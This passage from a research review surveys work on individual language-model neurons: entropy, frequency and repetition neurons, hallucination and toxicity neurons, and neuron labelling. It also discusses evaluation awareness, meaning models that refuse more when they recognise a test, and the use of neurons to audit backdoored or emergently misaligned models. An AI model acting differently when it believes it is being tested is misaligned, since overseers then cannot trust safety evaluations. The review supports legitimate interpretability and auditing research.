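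The mechanism described above can't explain these switches, because the models always chose the most likely token, and dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which token that is. The switches must come from the neurons' other effects. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons have smaller output vectors than other neurons, whereas entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large ones, so the two groups may function differently.

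Chat models often differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found mostly the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference. However, a neuron with the same weights can still be active more or less often if earlier layers have changed.

### Token-frequency neurons

When a model has little idea what comes next, a reasonable guess is to follow how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-410M that move the prediction towards or away from this baseline, and called them token-frequency neurons. Such a neuron shifts each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data. If *f* is the frequency and *c* is the size of the shift, then

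new logit = old logit + *c* × (log *f* − average of log *f*)

Suppose one token is 100 times as common as another. With *c* = 0.5, the shift multiplies the odds of the common token over the rare one by √100 = 10. With *c* = −0.5, it divides them by 10. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron can therefore change the ranking of tokens.

To identify these neurons, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the effect on the loss, then repeated this while holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction. For five selected neurons, the effect was much smaller the second time. This means that much of their effect on the loss comes from changing the logits along this direction.

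When one of these token-frequency neurons is more active, the model's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron's output vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. They also found token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, neither of which has gated neurons.

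### Repetition neurons

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same phrase, especially when they always choose the most likely token. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons responsible for this in four models, including the gated models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They had each model generate 1,000 texts that fell into repetition, and ranked neurons by how much their average activation increased from the 30 tokens before the repetition to its first 30 tokens. The top neurons were mostly in the middle layers and the last layer. In Gemma-2B, the top four became more active as the repetition went on.

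To test whether these neurons cause repetition, the researchers zeroed them in 100 new texts, starting where each text had begun to repeat. This prevented repetition in up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than zeroing random neurons. The text stayed fairly fluent. Most texts still repeated, so the neurons are only part of the cause.

They also added 1 to the neurons' activations in texts that had not repeated. This caused more repetition than doing the same to random neurons, which also caused a lot. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention, which looks more like a switch to copying than a general breakdown. But perplexity also rose sharply, and the random neurons were not matched for the length of their output vectors, so some of the extra repetition may come from disturbing the model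 more.

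## Neurons linked to hallucination, toxicity and safety behaviour

Readers may not notice when a language model makes something up. Researchers have looked for neurons linked to such false statements, to toxic language, and to behaviour that developers train into models on purpose, such as refusing dangerous requests. If a few neurons controlled these behaviours, developers could monitor or adjust them directly.

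### Neurons that predict false answers

A language model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that predict hallucination in six chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They defined H-Neurons as the neurons with positive weights in a sparse classifier trained to recognise false answers.

They asked each model trivia questions ten times over. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without admitting ignorance. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as a name. At each token, the researchers then measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to its layer's total output:

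contribution = |*a*| × |*v*| / |*y*|

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, |*v*| is the length of its output vector and |*y*| is the length of the layer's output. With *a* = −2, |*v*| = 1.5 and |*y*| = 30, the contribution is 0.1. The measure ignores the sign of the activation, so it doesn't show whether a gated neuron is adding or subtracting its output vector.

The classifier learned to separate the answer tokens of false answers from everything else, including the answer tokens of true answers. This should exclude neurons that respond to factual claims whether or not they are true. The classifier used an L1 penalty, and the neurons with positive weights made up 0.001% to 0.035% of each model's neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, about 35 of 348,160 neurons had positive weights.

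The researchers tested the classifiers on new answers and compared them with classifiers trained on equal numbers of random neurons. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six models, in percent.

| Questions | H-Neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 70.1 to 83.6 | 56.1 to 68.4 |
| Web searches (NQ-Open) | 63.3 to 71.5 | 53.0 to 59.7 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 66.0 to 75.5 | 52.8 to 66.9 |
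| Things that don't exist | 43.1 to 96.7 | 50.6 to 80.9 |

H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every comparison except Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things. Their success on biomedical questions shows that they detect more than the wording of trivia.

The accuracies are still modest for practical use. In the first three tests, half the answers were false. When false answers are rarer, a larger share of the warnings will be false alarms, for the same reason that a selective Paris neuron can be a poor predictor.

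### Amplifying H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues suggest that H-Neurons reflect over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model that invents an answer is giving the user what they asked for instead of admitting that it doesn't know. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four behaviours:

- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
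- following a passage that contains false information
- abandoning a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right"
- giving harmful information in response to a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training

All four generally became more common as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The trend was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, amplification first made the model more likely to abandon correct answers, then less likely.

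The researchers used random neurons as a control for detection but describe no such control for amplification. General damage to the models could therefore explain part of the effect, since a damaged model might overlook false premises or switch to wrong answers more often. Damage would not explain why the models became better at answering from a passage, but that test is a doubtful measure of over-compliance because the prompt told the model to use the passage.

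The classifier learned to predict false answers to ordinary questions, but none of the four tests measures how often a model gives them. Gao and colleagues caution that scaling these neurons isn't enough to control hallucination, because suppressing them can make a model less helpful.

### Whether H-Neurons predate fine-tuning

A base model is trained only to predict text, and developers then train it further to make a chat model. To find out which stage produces H-Neurons, Gao and colleagues took the classifiers they had trained on the chat models and applied them unchanged to the corresponding base models. In all six base models, the classifiers ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance on all three sets of real questions.

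They also compared each neuron's weights before and after the further training and ranked all neurons from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. The average rank of H-Neurons was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, compared with 0.5 for a typical neuron.

These results are good evidence that the signal predates fine-tuning. They don't show that the same neurons make a base model over-compliant, since the classifiers only detect false answers.

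### A second look at H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used stricter labels and found only two to nine H-Neurons per dataset.

The classifier could still detect hallucinations. In Gemma, it ranked a random false answer above a random true one 81% of the time on trivia, 97% on biomedical questions and 63% on web searches. These results aren't comparable with the original ones, although Cavus and colleagues describe them as exceeding those. They measured the improvement over guessing in this ranking score, whereas the original figures are improvements in accuracy over random neurons.

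The causal effect was small. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| H-Neurons zeroed | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| H-Neurons doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect because the drop from zeroing them was statistically significant in both models. But they tested that drop against no change, not against the drop from zeroing random neurons, which in Gemma was more than half as large.

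Zeroing H-Neurons also lowered the model's accuracy, but it should have raised accuracy if those neurons produced false answers. One possible explanation is that the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so a model that admitted ignorance more often would lose accuracy even if it made fewer false claims. Counting refusals and false answers separately would show whether this happened.

The study's main contribution is to examine whether other neurons could have been selected instead. When two neurons' activations are correlated, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and discard the other, and changing a few training examples can reverse the choice. Of the 22 H-Neurons in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had discarded.

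When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled training data, the overlap between two selections (the number of neurons in both, divided by the number in either) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. For example, two sets of nine neurons that share six have an overlap of 0.5. With an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the original H-Neurons remained among the top-ranked neurons.

The neurons selected for web searches and those selected for biomedical questions did not overlap, yet the classifier trained on web searches ranked false biomedical answers above true ones 81% of the time. Many different sets of neurons evidently carry the same information about whether an answer is false, much as many units of the 2017 LSTM carried information about sentiment. H-Neurons are therefore a convenient sample of the neurons that carry this information.

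### Neurons for fabricated citations

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same neurons predict every kind of false statement, as they should if hallucination is a single tendency. They used academic references, which have separate fields that can each be right or wrong. They had nine models write about 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory, then checked them against a public database and, where that was inconclusive, by web search. Two experts agreed with 93% of the automatic verdicts in a sample.

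Author names were usually the hardest field. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model got the author names right in more than 13.3% of cases.

The researchers then trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect errors in each field. A probe tested on its own field ranked a wrong entry above a right one 81% to 92% of the time. On other fields, it did so 46% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A signal for false author names is therefore almost no help in detecting a false title.

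Chen and colleagues next looked for what they call field-specific hallucination neurons. They measured contributions in the same way as Gao and colleagues but selected neurons more carefully. They used an elastic net penalty, repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs with a positive weight. Of the model's roughly 1.77 million MLP neurons, this left 224 for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues (the journal or conference) and 30 for DOIs (the identifiers that publishers assign to papers). When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met these criteria.

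To test causation, they scaled the activations of each field's neurons while the model wrote new references. As a control, they zeroed equal numbers of random neurons in five trials. The table shows the percentage of references in which the targeted field was correct.

| Field | No change | Zeroed | Halved | Doubled | Multiplied by 4 | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 76.5 | 73.2 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
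| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Multiplying the neurons by four made every targeted field worse. But with the title neurons, it also reduced author accuracy to 0% and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks like general damage. The random control covered only zeroing, so the effect of multiplying 224 random neurons by four is unknown. The DOI neurons give the best evidence of specificity, because multiplying them by four lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points and raised accuracy on all four other fields.

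Zeroing the neurons is the relevant test of whether they can be used to reduce errors, and the results were weak. Accuracy rose by more than six points for titles and authors, barely changed for DOIs, and fell for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so chance could easily produce a six-point difference.

The random control is also puzzling, because title accuracy fell by 16 points when zeroing at most 224 random neurons out of 1.77 million should do almost nothing. Perhaps tiny changes to the model lead it to cite different papers, some of which it reproduces less accurately. If so, the results are very noisy, and much of the advantage of the selected neurons over random ones comes from the unexplained drop in the control.

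As for side effects, nearly all the outputs kept the required format, but the researchers did not otherwise check fluency. The study gives good evidence that errors in different fields leave different traces inside the model, but much weaker evidence that a few dozen neurons cause the errors.

### Toxic output vectors and preference training

Toxicity neurons are named for what they add to the residual stream, not for the text that activates them. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on GPT-2 medium's residual stream to distinguish toxic comments from others, and selected the MLP neurons whose output vectors were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promote insults and swear words, and subtracting them from the residual stream made the model's text less toxic.

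To see how training a model to be less toxic affects these neurons, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text from each pair it is shown. The model's text became much less toxic, but the toxic output vectors hardly changed. Small changes elsewhere in the model shifted the residual stream so that the toxic neurons became less active. Making these neurons easier to activate brought the toxicity back, so the training had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

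In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much of DPO's effect passes through the toxic neurons in four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that these neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts in many other neurons, some of which wrote less in the toxic direction while others wrote more in the opposite one.

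Many small changes can add up to more than a few large ones. Suppose ten toxic neurons each write 0.1 less along the toxic direction, and 10,000 other neurons each write 0.0005 less. The toxic neurons then contribute 1 to the total reduction and the others contribute 5, so the toxic neurons account for only about 17% of it, even though their individual changes are the largest.

### Refusal and awareness of being tested

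Researchers have also found sets of neurons that affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. According to a summary by Cavus and colleagues, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) selected neurons by comparing activations during text generation. Intervening on about 5% of the neurons, which would be about 17,600 in Llama-2-7B, restored 90% of safety behaviour. The set overlapped significantly with neurons for helpfulness, although the two behaviours involved different activation patterns.

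Refusal can also depend on whether a model treats a prompt as a test. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes includes remarks such as "This appears to be a test", which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Earlier studies found that models refuse more often when their reasoning includes such remarks, so safety tests may overstate how cautiously a model behaves in ordinary use.

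Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, asked whether the remarks themselves cause the extra refusals. They studied QwQ-32B and three successive training stages of OLMo 3, another open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. For each neuron, they took the difference between its average activation in sentences that mention a test and its average in the rest of the same reasoning, then divided it by the standard deviation. They call the neurons with the largest positive or negative differences VEA neurons.

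They then held the top VEA neurons at their average activations from the rest of the reasoning. Doing this to 5,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test to at most 1.4%, from between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark. Random neurons, matched in number and layer, had little effect, though they were a fairly weak control because they excluded the 50,000 neurons with the largest differences. However, neurons selected on one benchmark also reduced mentions of a test on others, and accuracy on tests of general ability did not change.

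A model might stop mentioning tests but still recognise them. To check for this, Feng and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish text about testing from text about ordinary use. Intervening on the VEA neurons lowered the probe's score even before the model began to reason. Intervening on 30,000 of them lowered the score by 1.98, compared with 1.07 for random neurons, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the VEA neurons. This is only moderate evidence that the intervention reduced unspoken awareness.

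The intervention also had the side effect of reducing refusals. On harmful questions for which QwQ-32B never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention, intervening on 30,000 VEA neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while intervening on random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. Removing mentions of a test can't explain this drop, because the model made none on these questions.

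Feng and colleagues suspected that VEA neurons contribute to refusal directly through their output vectors, so they repeated the intervention but preserved the part of each layer's output along a direction associated with refusal. Mentions of tests remained rare, but the refusal rate partly recovered. They used this recovery to divide the fall in refusals into three parts.

For example, suppose the refusal rate falls from 60% to 40% under the plain intervention, but only to 50% when the researchers preserve the refusal component. The direct effect on refusal then accounts for 10 of the 20 points. If one of the other 10 points comes from responses that originally mentioned a test, losing those remarks explains at most that one point. The other nine come from responses that never mentioned one, so they must reflect unspoken awareness or some other internal change.

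In the actual data, the direct effect accounted for 48% to 57% of the fall, lost remarks for 4% to 10%, and the remainder for 39% to 47%. The estimate for lost remarks was not clearly different from zero. The estimate of the direct effect depends on how the researchers measured the refusal direction, and was 35% or 55% when they used a single direction from one layer.

The study therefore separates two effects of the same neurons rather than two groups of neurons. It also shows a risk for testers who suppress evaluation awareness to make safety tests more realistic. Unless they preserve the refusal component, they will directly weaken refusal and may conclude that the model is less safe than it is.

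OLMo mentioned tests about equally often after training on example responses and after DPO, but much more often after reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The number of neurons that clearly distinguished the two kinds of sentence also grew. Feng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that reinforcement learning produces the remarks through these neurons.

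### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and audit tools

Most tools for monitoring or controlling models have to be trained first. SAEs are trained on a large sample of activations, and probes on labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether individual MLP neurons could be used for the same purposes without further training. This depends partly on whether neurons have readable meanings, and Shone and Dunlap argue in Part 1 that they do.

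They used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of those passages, and a readout of what the neuron's output vector contributes to the model's output. The method doesn't require fitting a classifier to labelled data, but it relies on other AI systems to describe neurons and sometimes to choose them.

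The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when a developer has no labels, as with a kind of harm that nobody has catalogued yet.

Shone and Dunlap steered a model with the neurons' output vectors, which changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Like other tests of sufficiency, this doesn't show that the neurons normally drive the behaviour.

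Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit fine-tuned models. To check whether fine-tuning has given a model a hidden behaviour, an auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the base model. SAE features are less convenient for this, since an SAE trained on one model may not fit the other.

Shone and Dunlap tried the approach on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, behaviours that only a particular cue triggers. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. A third group had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. In these models, neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide hazardous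 knowledge rather than remove it.

The audits suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. This fits the evidence that H-Neurons predate fine-tuning and that DPO leaves toxic output vectors almost intact. Because a neuron's output vector may be nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, auditors can often learn more by comparing when and how strongly the neuron activates in each model.

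## Whether a neuron has one meaning

Anyone who monitors or audits a model through its neurons assumes that a person can say what each neuron does. Until recently, most researchers doubted this. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, surveyed the methods for labelling parts of a model and treated polysemanticity as a fundamental problem, because no single description fits a neuron that activates on many unrelated inputs. The doubts came mainly from labels that changed with the text researchers used, the theory of superposition, and the poor results of early attempts to describe neurons automatically. In October and November 2026, three studies together challenged all three grounds for doubt.

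### Labels that change with the text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and described an event. In those from the novels, characters took objects out of pockets and briefcases.

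Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. As a control, some sets came from random directions in the model's activation space instead of neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
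| Random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real, but they didn't carry over. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from the four collections occupy separate regions, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and to resemble one another, but what they have in common can differ between collections.

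They also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's axis. Within a single collection, this held for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they tested. Only 7.4% passed in both the novels and the question-answering passages, compared with about 6% expected by chance if results in the two collections were independent.

One reply is that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT's hidden-state dimensions rather than MLP neurons. The axes of the hidden state are largely arbitrary, so we would expect them to look no more meaningful than random directions, as they did. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, so the result doesn't transfer directly to them.

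*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers another reply, that MLP neurons which predict one particular next token may behave more consistently than others. The study also used a varied corpus, and the top prompts for each neuron it examined came from at least two parts of it. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

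For MLP neurons too, a label based on one kind of text may not hold for others. For example, one Pythia neuron looked like a detector of German word fragments but also activated on unrelated English phrases.

### Why superposition predicts mixed neurons

Superposition is a reason to expect polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

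Five features can be represented in two dimensions as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, and this works better when the features are rarely active. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.31, and the dot product of directions that aren't neighbours is −0.81. If only feature A is active, with a value of 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for A and 0 for everything else. If only A's two neighbours are active, each with a value of 1, the reading for A is 0.62, and the same subtraction leaves a false 0.31. When each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, both neighbours are active together only 1% of the time, so this error is rare enough to tolerate.

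If the two dimensions were two neurons, with A along the first axis, the first neuron's values for the five features would be 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. It would respond to all five, even if they were unrelated. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation for it. For example, if a layer with two neurons represents two features along its diagonals, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

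The best evidence from a real language model that a neuron can have more than one meaning comes from Pythia-1B, where three neurons identify the phrase "social security" only in combination. Gurnee and colleagues, who reported this in 2023, also found neurons that seemed to have one meaning, so their study doesn't show whether neurons in general do.

### Explaining neurons automatically

A person can read the top texts for a few hundred neurons, but large models have hundreds of thousands or more. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

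1. Explain. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which the neuron is very active, with the activation listed beside each token, and writes a short description.
2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives only the description and an excerpt, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction is an average of these numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives to each.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

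Most scores were low. Feldhus and Kopf report that about 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, while the count was about 1,700 in a 2023 audit of the method. Both counts are less than 1% of the model's neurons.

The audit in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that even high scores for OpenAI's neuron descriptions were unreliable. OpenAI scored each description on ten excerpts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong for one of the two years. If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, there is only about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

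Huang and colleagues instead tested descriptions in both directions, using a sample of 300 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote phrases that fit each description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description. The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases, and half of the text that activated them fit their descriptions. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in the sentences tested, and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

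This test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. A neuron that activated very strongly on days of the week and faintly on many other words would score badly. Randomly paired neurons and descriptions scored zero, so the descriptions did contain information about their neurons.

The researchers then tested whether the descriptions could identify neurons that matter for a task. They chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as converting miles to kilometres for numbers or naming a capital for locations. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well a matching description had scored, then replaced the top neurons' activations with those from another prompt to see whether the answer changed to match that prompt. Neurons chosen this way did somewhat better than random ones for numbers, but no better on most tasks.

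Neurons ranked by their measured activations on relevant words did much better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. The descriptions were therefore a worse guide to the neurons than the activations, so the labelling method was partly at fault. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected, and concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for studying causes.

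### Better descriptions of the same kind of unit

A low score can mean that the neuron has no short description, that the explainer missed it, or that the simulator misused it. The research organisation Transluce improved the last two. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a cost of about five cents per neuron. They worked in four stages:

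- They collected the excerpts that activated each neuron most, from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text.
- A language model proposed many descriptions per neuron. Instead of a number for every token, it saw excerpts with the most active tokens highlighted.
- A small model that they had trained as a simulator scored each description on held-out text, using the 20 strongest excerpts and five random ones.
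- They trained the explainer on the winning descriptions, used it to write 25 new ones for each neuron, and kept the best.

One neuron in the last layer shows why it helps to try many descriptions. Its top excerpts included English text in capitals, Russian and Italian. A description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about technical information scored 0.01. A third, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ", scored 0.86. The neuron had looked incoherent only because most of the descriptions were about the topic of the text and not its spelling.

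On a sample that people also labelled by hand, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human ones. These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the model, the simulator and the mix of excerpts all differ. The same weakness remains, because five random excerpts will rarely reveal that a description is too broad.

Because Llama's neurons are gated, Choi and colleagues wrote separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, which researchers now often call a neuron's two poles. One neuron's strongest negative activations were on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest, and its strongest positive ones were on phrases such as "east coast". A single description of both would have to be about coasts or regions in general.

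The descriptions cover only the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues note that the behaviour a researcher wants to explain sometimes depends on weaker activations, which the description may not fit. A single description can also hide a neuron's second use. To address this, *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to split a description into parts, group the parts into separate meanings, and refine each meaning against the neuron's activations.

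### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. The essay begins with image models, where researchers first described polysemantic neurons. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

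Cammarata and Chris Olah also found the circuit that introduced many readers to superposition. In the image model InceptionV1, a car feature in one layer seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports in the essay that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, so there is no sign that it stores anything. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

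InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural features that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The networks also stayed easy to interpret across a 300-fold range of sizes.

The range of network sizes matters because two accounts differ on what a network does when it runs short of neurons. Under superposition, unrelated features share neurons because they rarely occur together. On Cammarata's account, neurons become broader, so a small network has one neuron for cars where a large one has neurons for many kinds of car. Both accounts predict more specific neurons in larger networks, so only results from the small networks can distinguish the two.

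The essay proposes that most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its range during training to something close to what it already detects, then to something close to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

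For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B:

| Neuron poles | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2% to 4% |

Earlier studies found neurons to be far less interpretable. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The OpenAI project rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most lenient measure.

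Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations, the neuron's depth, and what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at earlier text and so missed that the next word was "boat". Looking only at strong activations in small samples, Cammarata puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

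The essay makes a good case that one famous example was a mistake and that architecture affects how readable neurons are. It is less conclusive about language models, because the three "social security" neurons are separate evidence that reinterpreting an image circuit doesn't explain. Cammarata's test still applies to them, though. An outside classifier can add up their activations, but that doesn't show whether any later neuron in the model does so.

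Recursive generalization must also be falsifiable. Most pairs of ideas can be linked through enough small steps, so a sympathetic reader could find a chain for almost any mixture. Tracking what the neuron responds to during training would test the explanation, because we could check whether the intermediate steps appear in order. If nobody recorded the model's training, a fair test would be whether raters can distinguish a neuron's actual activations from an invented mixture drawn from two different neurons.

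### What strong activations do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on November 10, 2026 by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, is the technical companion to the essay. The model studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

The researchers first removed weak activations, keeping only the strongest 7.8% in the chosen experts in each run and setting the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. With a starting loss of 2, that increase would lower the typical probability of the right next token by about 6%. Neurons had most of their influence on later layers when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

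This shows that weak activations contribute little on average. They could still matter for a particular rare behaviour, because rare behaviours barely affect a loss averaged over ordinary text.

Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's meanings by looking at both the text that activates it and how the model uses it. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They grouped activations with similar traces into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

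Grouping by use improves on reading the texts that activate a neuron most, but a clustering method always produces groups, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions could look as meaningful as neurons. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random-direction baselines. The claim that neurons are natural units depends on this comparison, because if random mixtures of neurons had equally few modes, the small number would reflect the method or the text.

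AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was highly active. Substituting these values for the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
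- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

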